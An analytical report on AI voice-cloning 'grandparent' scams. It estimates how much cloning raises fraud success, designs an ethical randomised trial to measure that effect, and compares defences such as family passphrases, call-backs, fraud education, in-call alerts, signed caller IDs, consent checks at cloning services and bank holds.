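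A survey by Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, at least has a comparison group. In Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report*, 53% of people who lost money to a scam had received a deepfake voice call, compared with 22% of people scammers targeted without success. The odds ratio is (0.53 / 0.47) / (0.22 / 0.78) = 4. A quarter of all respondents lost money. If scammers targeted nearly all the others, about 44% of people who got a deepfake call lost money to some scam, compared with about 17% of people who didn't get one, a ratio of about 2.7.

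That is within the range of the calculation above, but it is weak evidence about cloning because the loss may not have come from the deepfake call. People who answer every unknown number will receive more deepfake calls and more of every other scam. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 934 known scam victims with an average age of 75, linked habits such as answering unknown numbers and talking to telemarketers to more incidents.

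An official figure may not come soon. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in April 2025 that the government produce a single estimate of scams across all agencies, but the FBI disagreed.

### Little or a lot

The argument that cloning adds little is based on the success of distress scams before cloning, and on losses to those scams growing no faster in 2025 than losses to government impersonation. A central loss ratio of 1.09 would be too small to detect in data like these.

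People who expect a large effect can accept all of that and point out that the inputs multiply. Raising the share of cloned calls to 60% alone increases losses by 27%, and raising the success ratio to 3.5 alone increases them by 51%. Raising both increases losses by 152%. The same technology may well raise both, since software that can hold a conversation can presumably also search for a grandson's videos and match him to a grandmother.

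Better targeting also makes fraud more successful. Rocha Flores and colleagues found that employees were more likely to fall for a phishing email when it contained more information about them. A scammer who finds a grandson's voice to clone also learns his name and perhaps where he is that week. An actor with the same information would also do better, so this gain comes from the research, not the voice. Studies that compare a well-researched clone with a stranger who knows nothing about the family will therefore overestimate the effect of the cloned voice.

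There is less evidence that the effect is already large. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) calls AI scams, including voice cloning, "far more convincing and effective than traditional scams", but the success rates it gives are for phishing emails.

The two views differ over a fairly small number of people. In the earlier example of 1,000 answered calls, an actor gets 20 payments and 980 failures. Most of the 980 would fail with any voice, because the target has no grandson, has heard of the scam, or doesn't have the money. The success ratio depends on how many of them hang up only because the voice is wrong. The ratio is 1.45 if there are 9 such people and 3.5 if there are 51. Neither number seems absurd, and no experiment so far has been able to count these people.

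## Designing a trial that would measure the uplift directly

To count the people who hang up only because the caller doesn't sound like the relative they claim to be, researchers would have to phone many older adults and randomly assign the voice each one hears. They would recruit each older volunteer together with a younger relative who knows the plan and agrees to let the researchers use their voice. Some weeks later, the volunteer would get a single call and hear a short recording of a speaker who greets them as that relative and asks a small favour, in the same words for everyone.

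### Three voices

One group of volunteers would hear a clone of the relative's voice, a second would hear a stranger of the same sex and similar age claiming to be the relative, and a third would hear a real recording of the relative. Comparing the first two groups would give the compliance ratio, the input that most affected the estimate of success per call.

A group that hears the relative's real voice helps explain a finding of no uplift. Suppose 5% of volunteers comply with the clone and 5% with the stranger. If 5% also comply with the real relative, the voice makes little difference to this request, and a better clone probably wouldn't either. If 15% comply with the real relative, the clone was poor, and a better one might raise compliance.

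Researchers could therefore run the trial in two stages and start with only the real voice and the stranger's. If the real voice doesn't raise fraud success above the stranger's, they can stop without having cloned anybody. Stopping there could miss an effect of cloning, because a clone can seem more trustworthy than the original, at least to strangers.

If one unusually persuasive actor plays the stranger, the clone could appear to have no effect. The trial can avoid this by using each relative's recording twice, once for the relative's own family and once as the stranger's voice for another family, so that every voice is familiar to one volunteer and unfamiliar to another. Adding a group that hears a clone of the stranger would test whether artificial speech itself puts people off, but it would make the trial a third larger.

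### The number on the screen

Half of the volunteers assigned to each voice would see the relative's number, and half would see an unfamiliar one. This would separate the effect of the voice from that of the number, which the experiment with seven pairs of relatives and friends couldn't do. Tu and colleagues decided against imitating a real contact's number for legal and ethical reasons, and had the university's telephone department create a new contact instead. If the relative consents, the call can come from their own phone, so there is no need to imitate the number.

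The voice and the number need different analyses. The voice cannot affect who answers, so researchers can fairly compare the voices among people who did. But the number affects who answers, and people who pick up only for family are probably more cautious than people who pick up for anyone, so researchers have to calculate its effect over everyone they called.

The researchers should not leave voicemails, because the voice could then affect who calls back. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020), 67% of American adults said they usually don't answer calls from unknown numbers but check for a message.

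### A request that costs nothing

The trial needs to measure an act that resembles paying a scammer but does no harm. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes a mock scam call to past victims of telemarketing fraud. The caller offered help with a government grant for a $279 fee, but asked them only to accept a package containing an invoice. The researchers sorted the responses into four grades, from unequivocal acceptance to unequivocal refusal, so they did not have to count "unsure" as "yes".

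For a simulated call from a relative, a token transfer would be more realistic. The researchers could put $20 for each volunteer into an account they control, and the caller would ask the volunteer to send $10 to a new recipient. The researchers would block the transfer and let the volunteer keep the full $20.

The relative would also note whether the volunteer contacted them before sending the money. Agreeing without checking is probably the best single outcome to measure, because a family-emergency scam usually fails once the target reaches the real grandchild. But researchers would have to wait perhaps half an hour before explaining the experiment, which is tolerable if the caller asks for $10 but would be cruel if he claimed to be in jail.

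So the trial would leave out fear, and couldn't show whether panic makes a clone more or less useful.

Another randomly chosen group would get no call, but would hear one of the recordings in a questionnaire and say what they would do. Comparing the ratio from their answers with the ratio from the calls would give a measured correction for stated intentions, replacing the estimate's guess of between 0.6 and 1.5. This group has to be separate from the people called, because questions about odd requests would put those people on guard.

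Laboratory tests may not closely predict how people respond to fraud at home. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days, and later had them rate how suspicious emails seemed in the laboratory. People who did worse in the laboratory tended to fall for more of the emails at home, but the correlation was only −0.21, so the laboratory score accounted for about 4% of the variation in behaviour.

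### How many people to call

Suppose 5% of volunteers comply with the stranger and the researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. They would usually ask for 80% power, meaning that four out of five trials of this size would find the difference if it is real. They would also test at the 5% level, so that only one trial in 20 would find a difference if the voice did nothing. The number of people needed for each voice is

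n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 = 431, or about 430 people who answer for each voice.

The number changes a great deal with the starting rate and the size of the effect.

| Compliance with the stranger's voice | People per voice if a clone multiplies it by 1.45 | People per voice if a clone doubles it |
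|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,600 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 430 |
| 20% | 350 | 80 |

The trial would need 430 people per voice who answer the phone. In the Chicago experiment, 19% of the older people answered the first attempt and 29% answered at least one of two. In the Pew survey, 19% of adults said they generally answer unknown numbers, and older people were less likely to. With two attempts and a 29% answer rate, the researchers would have to call about 1,480 volunteers per voice, or 4,450 for three voices. With one attempt and a 19% answer rate, they would need about 6,800 for three voices. Each volunteer would also need a relative willing to record a message.

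To detect the previous section's central estimate, a rise from 2% to 2.9%, the trial would need nearly 48,000 pairs at a 29% answer rate, which isn't feasible. Researchers will have to choose a request that more people agree to, but the clone then has less room to raise the rate. If the odds ratio is the same as in a rise from 5% to 10%, a starting rate of 20% rises to about 35% rather than doubling to 40%, and the trial needs 140 people per voice instead of 80.

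Many more people would answer calls from the relative's own number, so that half of the trial would need fewer calls. Testing whether a clone adds more on an unfamiliar number than on a familiar one would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

Researchers also can't save money by calling the same people repeatedly, as Pehlivanoglu's group did with emails. Each call has to end with an explanation, and after that the volunteer knows what to expect.

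### Consent in advance or an explanation afterwards

Most earlier experiments didn't ask participants for consent. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* notes that the researchers behind the mock grant call selected past victims without their consent. Tu and colleagues argued that people who knew about the study would have behaved differently, and tried to limit the harm by calling each person only once and briefing the university's security staff, so that anyone who reported the call would be told it was research. The ethics board, which had paused the calls after complaints, decided that the study's benefits outweighed the harm.

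The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* quotes four conditions from the US federal rules for skipping consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, it must not harm participants' rights and welfare, it must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should get the relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

A trial with cloned relatives would struggle to meet the conditions for waiving consent. A relative has to sign up before it can start, so under a waiver a grandson would in effect be volunteering his grandmother for a deception without her knowledge. It is also hard to argue that getting consent is impracticable, because all of Pehlivanoglu's volunteers gave it. They thought the study was about how well people understand themselves and others. Once they learned the truth, they could withdraw their data, and none did.

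That cover story is also a problem because some grandmothers would refuse to take part if they knew a machine was going to imitate their grandson. Under the University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024), researchers shouldn't deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate.

The best compromise is probably what *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* calls authorized deception. Volunteers learn beforehand that some of what the researchers tell them will be misleading, then decide whether to join. For this trial, researchers might tell volunteers on the consent form that over the next six months the study will test responses to everyday letters, emails and calls, some of them misleading, and that one may seem to come from somebody they know. Disclosing the possible impersonation will make people warier, but it is what they would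 most want to know.

The trial would need a full ethics review even if participants agreed in advance to be deceived. US rules exempt some harmless behavioural studies, and according to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, these can include studies that use deception the participant has authorised. But the exemption doesn't cover studies that people are likely to find offensive or embarrassing, and it is embarrassing to be fooled by an imitation of a grandson's voice.

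### Distress, dementia and the voice files

The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* rules out deception that causes significant emotional harm, so the trial's calls cannot use a story about an accident, an arrest or a kidnapping. A researcher should also listen to each call and end it as soon as the volunteer sounds upset.

Explaining the experiment to participants is harder than usual, because a woman who has just mistaken a clone for her grandson has no reason to trust the next voice on the line. Tu's team recorded the explanation in a researcher's own voice to show that the scam was over. In this trial, the researcher should also ask her to call her grandson on the number she already has. A longer explanation can follow the next day. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a phishing experiment on the staff of a government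 ministry, told everyone the next day about its purpose, design and privacy protections, and where to send questions. Nobody should have to wait much longer than that. The pandemic disrupted the explanations in Yu and colleagues' study, and the team was still giving them when the paper came out, almost two years after the calls.

People with dementia raise the hardest questions because they may be unable to consent meaningfully to a deception, and may forget the explanation but remember that their grandson was short of money. Among people who spoke to the Chicago agent, those with dementia complied most often, so excluding them would be easier but would leave out the most compliant group. Pehlivanoglu's study excluded them by screening everyone over 55. A trial could include people with mild impairment if a clinician confirms that they understand the form, and people with more severe impairment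 only if a legal representative agrees and a carer is in the room during the call. The representative shouldn't be the relative whose voice the researchers are cloning.

The trial also puts the relatives at risk, because a scammer would want to steal a clone of a grandson's voice stored beside his grandmother's phone number. The researchers should make all the clips before the first call, then delete the voice model and the original samples. They should store the clips separately from the phone numbers and delete the clips after the last call. Someone outside the team should confirm that everything has been deleted, including any copies held by the company that supplied the software. Relatives should be able to have all their material destroyed at any time.

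### How the trial could go wrong

Asking volunteers for consent also warns them. In the mock grant experiment, people warned about the same scam were less likely to accept outright two weeks later, but not four weeks later. A warning about a different scam still worked after four weeks. A consent form that mentions misleading calls is more like the second warning, so waiting a month before calling may not be enough. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning each volunteer a delay of one to six months and seeing whether compliance rises with the delay. If it is still rising at six months, the measured rates are too low. The ratio of compliance with the clone to compliance with a stranger may also be wrong, since a wary listener might reject the stranger more easily but still accept a good clone.

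During a long wait for the test, a volunteer could also mistake a real scam for it and play along to help the study. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that adults aged 60 and over are more likely than younger adults to get scam attempts every day. The form should therefore state that the study will never ask for the volunteer's own money or bank details, and give a number to call about anything suspicious. Frequent calls to that number would show that volunteers are looking out for the test.

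The people most wary of scams may never join the trial. In *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research*, a coordinator thought that fear of fraud was hurting recruitment. Scheduling calls in advance helped a little, but the trial's simulated scam calls have to be unexpected. Comparing the volunteers' scam awareness with that of older adults in general would show how unusual the volunteers are.

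Relatives and neighbours may warn each other about the calls. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over, who often turned to people they trusted for help spotting scams. News of a strange call would travel quickly through a family or a retirement home. At Tu's university, one school noticed the calls in under three hours. If warnings spread, the compliance rate would fall from the first calls in a building to the last. If the researchers assign the voices at random within each building, warnings should reduce all the rates by about the same proportion, which would distort the ratio less. The trial would still need more people, because lower rates make the difference harder to detect. If rates of 5% and 10% fell to 2.5% and 5%, the researchers would need about 900 people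 per voice instead of 430.

A cloned voice that sounds right through headphones may not sound right over a phone line. If so, the real voice would do much better than the clone in the trial, and the clone would do about as well as a stranger's voice. The researchers could catch the problem earlier by playing the clips over ordinary phone calls to other members of the family, with their agreement, and asking who is speaking. They shouldn't drop the bad clones from the main result, because criminals would use those too.

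The trial would have to recruit extra people with dementia from the start and analyse them separately, or its ratio would apply only to older adults whose memory is still fairly good. Dementia affected 13% of the people in the Chicago sample but only 9% of those the agent spoke to, and that group was already much older than most samples. At 9%, a trial with 430 answers per voice would include about 40 people with dementia for each voice. If half of them complied, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, too wide a range to show what the clone added.

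## Family passphrases, call-backs, training and call alerts

A trial like that would take years, and families have to decide now how to protect themselves. Much of the official advice concerns the call itself. The FBI's December 2024 alert, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, recommends that families choose a secret word or phrase to verify one another. If a call seems to come from a bank or another organisation, it recommends hanging up, looking up the number and calling it directly. It also suggests listening closely to a caller's tone and word choice to tell a loved one from a clone.

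Listening closely is probably the weakest of these defences. In the listening tests, people often took clones for real voices, and older listeners accepted synthetic speech more readily than younger ones. Advising people to listen closely could even help a criminal with a good clone, because a grandmother who hears nothing wrong will feel that she has checked who is calling.

### A secret that the clone doesn't contain

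A passphrase is a word or question that a family chooses in advance so that its members can prove who is calling. Software can copy a grandson's voice from a holiday video, but the video doesn't contain the passphrase, so the check removes the advantage that cloning gives a caller. It also stops an impostor who imitates the grandson without cloning and blames a cold for sounding different, since he doesn't know the passphrase either.

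Some families have adopted a passphrase without official prompting. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and partially sighted people about proving their identity to US government agencies. One woman said that fake family-emergency calls had targeted older people she knew, and that a neighbour had lost $15,000. Her family then agreed on code words. She also gave agencies false answers to their security questions and memorised them, because anyone could find the true answers in obituaries or public databases. For the same reason, an arbitrary word is probably a safer family passphrase than a pet's name, which may be on Facebook.

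LaRubbio and colleagues held focus groups with people aged 70 to 94 who lived in an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many of them had also agreed on code words, while others preferred to ask something only a relative would know. When a caller claimed to be one woman's grandson, she told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

Her question worked because the caller knew nothing about the family. A criminal who has cloned a particular grandson's voice must already know who he is, and probably knows his name. Simple family questions work well against the old version of the scam but poorly against the new one, while a passphrase that nobody has ever posted online works against both.

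It is unclear how many families have a passphrase. Malwarebytes, a company that sells security software, surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland in March 2026. The share who had created a family code word is 18% in Malwarebytes' *Face Value* (2026) but 13% in the press release for the same survey (Malwarebytes, 2026). Neither source breaks the figure down by age. Both figures are far below the 81% who worry about someone stealing their family's likeness.

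### How many calls a passphrase would stop

A passphrase can stop a payment only if the family has agreed on one and the person who answers the call remembers it and asks for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of families have a passphrase, the person who answers remembers it in 70% of those families, and 60% of those who remember it ask for it. The passphrase then stops 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 12.6% of the calls that would otherwise have succeeded.

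| Change to the example | Have one | Remember it | Ask for it | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 60% | 12.6% |
| 13% have one, as in the press release | 13% | 70% | 60% | 5.5% |
| 18% have one, as in the report | 18% | 70% | 60% | 7.6% |
| Everyone who has one remembers it | 30% | 100% | 60% | 18% |
| Everyone who remembers it asks | 30% | 70% | 100% | 21% |
| Every family has one | 100% | 70% | 60% | 42% |

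Persuading more families to choose a passphrase would help most, because the share that have done so is the lowest of the three rates. Even then, more than half of the calls would succeed. The figures also assume that families with a passphrase would otherwise be as likely to lose money as everyone else. These families are probably more careful, in which case the passphrase stops fewer frauds than the table shows.

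No published trial appears to have tested whether passphrases stop payments. The trial described in the previous section could test this if the researchers asked a random half of the families to agree on a passphrase. If 10% of volunteers complied with a clone and the passphrase stopped 42% of them, compliance would fall to 5.8%. Detecting that would take about 640 answered calls in each group, which is feasible. The researchers would also learn how many families remembered the word and asked for it, and could replace the invented rates with measured ones.

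### Why people with a passphrase might still pay

The easiest failure to prevent is the older person forgetting the passphrase. She only has to remember that a word exists and recognise it when she hears it, so a note beside the phone would be enough. The note may matter most for people with failing memories, who were especially likely to comply once the Chicago agent reached them. The real grandson has to recall the word after an actual accident, which is harder. If he can't, WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, advises families to hang up and call back on the number in their address book.

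Panic is harder to deal with, because a frightened person may not think of a passphrase she chose two years earlier. Del Mastro, for example, believed that a cartel would hurt her daughter if she disobeyed. StaySafeOnline, a website run by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, offers a practice conversation with an AI voice that may cry or yell. Rehearsal seems sensible, though a person practising knows that nobody is in danger. A grandson could also ask for the passphrase now and then during ordinary calls, so that using it becomes a habit.

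In a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 people for Starling Bank, a British bank that promotes "safe phrases", 8% said they would send whatever a friend or relative needed in such a call, even if it seemed strange. Susan Donald did much the same. For people like this, the family would have to make the passphrase a condition of sending any money.

A criminal might also learn the word, as LBC's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* notes. NASA Federal Credit Union's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* advises families to keep it off social media. The person who answers the phone should ask for the word and never say it first, because a frightened person who offers it as a prompt gives it to the caller.

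A family passphrase is less useful against a caller who poses as a relative's lawyer. A lawyer would have no reason to know the passphrase, so failing to give it proves little, and he has an obvious excuse for why the grandson can't come to the phone. If the supposed lawyer makes the whole call, the grandmother never hears a supposed grandson she could test. A family's rule therefore has to cover anyone who asks for money on a relative's behalf, not just a relative who calls in trouble.

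### When a familiar voice stops people asking

The voice may also affect whether people use the passphrase at all. Several focus group participants said they would have to find a call suspicious before they thought of checking, and LaRubbio and colleagues expect fake calls to become harder to notice as the technology improves. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to be less guarded when a voice's tone colour resembles that of someone they know.

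A 2024 fraud in Hong Kong suggests how this might happen. A finance worker at the engineering company Arup suspected phishing, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call on which everyone looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. They were all fakes, and he paid out about $25.6 million. Because the call had video as well as sound, the case shows only that people who seem familiar can overcome a correct suspicion, not whether a cloned voice alone would.

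If a clone has this effect on grandparents, passphrases could reduce fraud and still increase cloning's advantage. In the central estimate, 1,000 answered calls lead to 20 payments with an actor's voice and 29 with a clone, a difference of 9. If 60% of the people who remember the passphrase ask for it in both cases, it prevents 12.6% of the payments in each, leaving 17.5 and 25.3, and the difference falls to about 8. But if only 30% ask when they hear a clone, while 60% still ask when they hear an actor, cloned calls lead to 27.2 payments. The difference then grows to nearly 10, and the success ratio rises from 1.45 to 1.55.

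Families can avoid this by always asking for the passphrase when someone urgently wants money, however convincing the voice sounds.

### Hanging up and calling back

Calling the relative on a saved number requires no agreement in advance. It works against a cloned voice, an actor and a false attorney, because all three depend on the target not reaching the real person. Del Mastro learned the truth as soon as she rang her daughter. A saved number matters because redialling the number on the screen may reach the criminals again.

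The weakness of calling back is that the relative may not answer. Some focus-group participants thought a call-back would be useless if they couldn't get through at once. An unanswered call might even make the story more believable, since someone under arrest or in hospital wouldn't pick up. Sharon Brightwell's caller reportedly said that the authorities had taken the daughter's phone. NASA Federal Credit Union suggests calling another relative or a trusted person who can find out what is happening. One focus-group participant suggested asking the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, then ringing that person.

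Suppose, again with invented figures, that the relative answers 70% of call-backs and another relative settles the matter in half of the remaining cases, so that 85% of call-backs expose the fraud. Call-backs would then stop as many payments as the passphrase does in the 12.6% example if only about 15% of the people who would otherwise have paid hung up and called. Even that may be hard to achieve, because these people currently don't check, often because the caller has told them not to. Del Mastro's caller ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and kept her on the line for hours. Someone in her position may need a second phone, or another person in the house, to make the call.

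Older people can also avoid the problem by not answering unknown callers. In AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), 16% of people aged 50 and over said they answer calls from people they don't know at least half the time, compared with 25% of younger adults. One man in the focus groups constantly followed his grandson's advice that anyone with something important to say will leave a message. But other participants had missed time-sensitive medical notifications by ignoring unknown callers, and a criminal can leave a message in a cloned voice. Calling back on a saved number is a good way to check such a message, too.

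### Teaching people to recognise fraud

Education has much better evidence behind it than passphrases do, though most of that evidence concerns other kinds of fraud. The review *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes one of the largest trials, run jointly by the University of Southern California and the FINRA Foundation. The researchers invited 2,600 members of a representative American internet panel and randomly gave them a short video about investment fraud, a short text about it, or nothing. Participants then considered three investment offers, two of which showed signs of fraud.

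Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) found that the lessons made people better at recognising fraudulent offers, and that the improvement shrank over time but lasted at least three months. The design registered by Burke and Perez-Arce (2019) in *Educational Interventions to Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* had planned for this decline. Three months after the first lesson, half of the people who had seen the video got the text, and half of those who had read the text got the video. Six months after the first lesson, people who had received the reminder were nine percentage points more likely than the control group to answer all five questions in a knowledge test correctly, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. The researchers conclude that the protection may last if people repeat the lesson.

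The trial provides only limited evidence about family-emergency calls. Participants judged offers on a screen, with no caller and no time pressure. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) also report in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* that the benefits were concentrated among people who were more likely to invest, particularly the financially sophisticated. If phone fraud follows a similar pattern, warnings would mostly help people who were already fairly hard to fool.

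In the mock grant calls to past fraud victims, which were closer to real scam calls, a warning about the same scam stopped protecting people within four weeks. A campaign that tells families about passphrases only once might therefore lose much of its effect before most of them get a scam call.

### Warnings that make people cautious but not more accurate

Newer trials have tested whether people can learn to spot a fake, with less encouraging results. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults judged whether emails were legitimate before and after either reading training material or training interactively. Neither age group got better at telling legitimate emails from scams. Instead, people in both types of training were biased towards calling emails scams.

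*Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in MINDSET*, a study published in January 2026, found the same with voices. Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University, suspected that many Scots take any voice with a local accent for a real person because they assume software can't produce one. In his first experiment, with 150 people, a short message explaining that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects made listeners significantly less likely to call voices human. His second experiment, with another 150, tested a message about the risks of AI deception, alone and together with the first message. Only the information about what AI can do had a measurable effect.

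This is useful for anyone writing a warning, because many warnings describe the danger but not how good the copies are. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* calls such education the most effective protection against AI voice scams. But the participants labelled voices, and nobody asked them for money. According to the same press release, the messages didn't improve people's ability to tell real voices from artificial ones. In the terms used earlier, the messages changed listeners' bias but not their sensitivity.

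Whether that does harm depends on how people act on their doubts. Suppose that a warning makes Ann, the invented listener who trusted most voices, as wary as Beth, and that one in every 1,000 calls from relatives uses a clone. Over 1,000 calls, her chance of catching the clone rises by 30 percentage points, and she doubts about 300 more genuine calls. If she rings back each time, she makes about 300 more short phone calls, and she would probably give up the habit long before that. If she hangs up and does nothing, she might ignore a grandson who really is in hospital.

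Education needn't have this side effect. In their investment trial, Burke and colleagues found no evidence that the lessons made people less willing to invest in general, because participants learned to recognise signs of fraudulent offers, such as a promise of high returns without risk. A good clone has few or no audible signs, so lessons on listening for clones can only make people warier of every voice.

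Teaching people to recognise suspicious requests should work better and protect them equally from human impersonators and voice clones, since the requests hardly change when a criminal clones a voice. Real relatives seldom need gift cards or cash in a box, and a real court doesn't send a ride-share driver to collect bail. AARP found that 82% of American adults recognise a request to buy gift cards for an urgent financial matter as a common scam tactic, so people can evidently learn such warning signs.

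Constant warnings may also wear people out. In the Malwarebytes survey, one in three people had begun to ignore security warnings altogether. One woman in the focus groups said she expected to "hit the wrong button at some time" and was very nervous about it. It isn't clear that this kind of fear protects people, and it burdens those who may never get a cloned call.

### Alerts during the call

Software that listens to the conversation could warn people when they need it, without relying on their memory. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, built such a system from 571 recorded cases in which Korean criminals posed as prosecutors. They trained small language models to judge whether a conversation was a scam and to predict what the scammer would say next. The idea is that people who read the caller's next line before hearing it will become certain that the caller is following a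 script.

The team, which includes members of the Korean National Police Agency, tested this on three groups of 30 people aged 20 to 59. Everyone heard the same 40 lines of a fake prosecutor's call, in five stages, and rated their suspicion after each stage. One group got no alerts. Another got a single alert in the fourth stage, when the caller asked about bank accounts. The third saw predictions of the caller's next words throughout, with a warning sound and the police logo.

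| Stage of the call | No alerts | One alert, in stage 4 | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. The accusation | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. A "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Questions about bank accounts | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Notice of a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

*Average suspicion; higher scores mean more suspicion.*

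Suspicion differed significantly between the groups only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the single alert and no alert, and concluded that one-off alerts produce only temporary awareness. Their averages give little support for that conclusion, because three of the five ratings came before the single alert appeared. In the final stage, people who had seen it were still 1.2 points more suspicious than those who had seen no alert, and within 0.1 points of those who had seen predictions throughout. With 30 people per group, a gap of 0.1 is no evidence of a difference. A single alert when the caller turns to money may work as well as continuous predictions, and would be much simpler for an older person to follow.

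Neither result shows that alerts stop payments. The researchers told participants beforehand that the call might be a scam, because fully deceiving them would have been unethical, so participants were suspicious from the start. None of them was over 59, and none could lose money. The test used a fake prosecutor, who resembles the false attorney, but no crying relative. The attorney's longer conversation gives software far more to analyse than a few sobbed words from a "grandson".

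People may switch such a system off if it raises too many false alarms. The best of the small models judged 98% of the test conversations correctly and, based on its reported errors, wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine ones. If one call in 1,000 were a scam, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every scam caught. The rate in daily life could be higher or lower, because all the genuine examples were police officers summoning someone to an interview. A real call from a grandson who has crashed his car and needs money would be much harder to judge, and a false alarm there would do the most harm.

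An alert also has to reach someone holding the phone to their ear. Kim and colleagues designed theirs to appear on a smartphone while the user talks on speakerphone, which excludes anyone with a landline. Spoken warnings may suit older people better. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes an experiment in which blind people were phoned with simulated scam calls, some carrying a spoken warning, and had the study explained to them afterwards. Like most people with a phone at their ear, the participants had to act on sound alone. As the title indicates, the warnings had an effect.

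Phone makers have begun to build in their own call alerts, including Google on some Pixel phones. The number of warnings a phone displays doesn't measure how much fraud the alerts prevent, because some people who were warned would have hung up anyway. A company could measure this by turning the alerts on for a random half of the customers who agree to take part, then comparing how many in each half report a loss.

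### Signed phone numbers

Phone companies have a different kind of check, which verifies the caller's number. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature, with a grade for how confident it is that the caller may use that number. The American version is called STIR/SHAKEN. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying callers' identities, points out that the signature covers only the number and its assignment, not who is speaking or what happens once the call connects.

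Signing is therefore most useful against a criminal who displays the grandson's own number. The small experiment with relatives and friends suggests that a familiar voice is very persuasive when it comes from a trusted number, although a false caller ID had mixed effects in the larger experiment on university staff. If signing prevented that combination, the criminal would have to use the cloned voice to convince a listener who was already wondering about an unfamiliar number. But a criminal can get a valid signature by calling from a number he has legitimately rented. An older person who thinks a "verified" mark means the caller is honest would then be worse off.

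Under Australian rules from 2025, phone companies have to label a text "Unverified" if the sender's name isn't on an official register. *BVI* notes that voice calls have no equivalent, even though a criminal can improvise on the phone. A similar register for calls could help against callers who pose as banks. It wouldn't help much against callers who pose as a grandson, because it would list only organisations and his family already has his number.

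### Consent checks at the voice-cloning services

Voice-cloning companies can act before any call by refusing to copy a voice without its owner's permission. In March 2025, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports published an assessment of six popular services. Arshad reports that four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let Consumer Reports' researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. None of the four checked by technical means whether the speaker had agreed, and users only had to tick a box declaring that they were entitled to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder to clone somebody without consent.

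A tick-box doesn't stop anyone who is already planning a fraud. Checks that require the speaker to take part would be an obstacle, since the criminal has only a recording. But the review is more than a year old, and the services may have changed their rules since. Some criminals would also move to software they can run on their own computers, where no company can check anything.

In the estimate of the uplift, consent checks and the precautions families take with their own voices affect the share of calls that use a clone. The FBI, for example, advises making social media accounts private, and 19% of people in the Malwarebytes survey said they had turned off their voicemail recording. Because a clone now needs only a few seconds of speech, a family would have to remove nearly every recording of their voices to make much difference.

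If better consent checks halved the share of cloned calls in the central case, from 20% to 10%, total losses would fall by about 4%. A perfect check that removed every clone would prevent only 8% of losses, because actors would go on making the other calls. A passphrase that stopped 12.6% of all calls would prevent more. In the high case, where cloning accounts for 66% of losses before counting any extra calls, a perfect check would prevent far more than the passphrase. Whether to spend money on consent checks instead of passphrases and call-backs therefore depends heavily on how much cloning raises fraud success, which nobody has yet measured.

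## Bank holds, teller questions and payment delays

A grandmother who has believed the caller, forgotten the passphrase and driven to the bank can still keep her money if the bank delays the withdrawal. Whether the delay works depends much less on which voice she heard than on whether she learns the truth before the money is gone. Victims of family-emergency scams usually learn the truth within hours, so a delay of a day or two would probably defeat most of these scams.

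Holds should therefore stop about the same share of payments with or without a clone. The central estimate has 20 payments to an actor and 29 to a clone. If holds stopped 30% of each, 14 and 20.3 would remain. The clone would then add about 6 victims instead of 9, and the success ratio would stay at 1.45.

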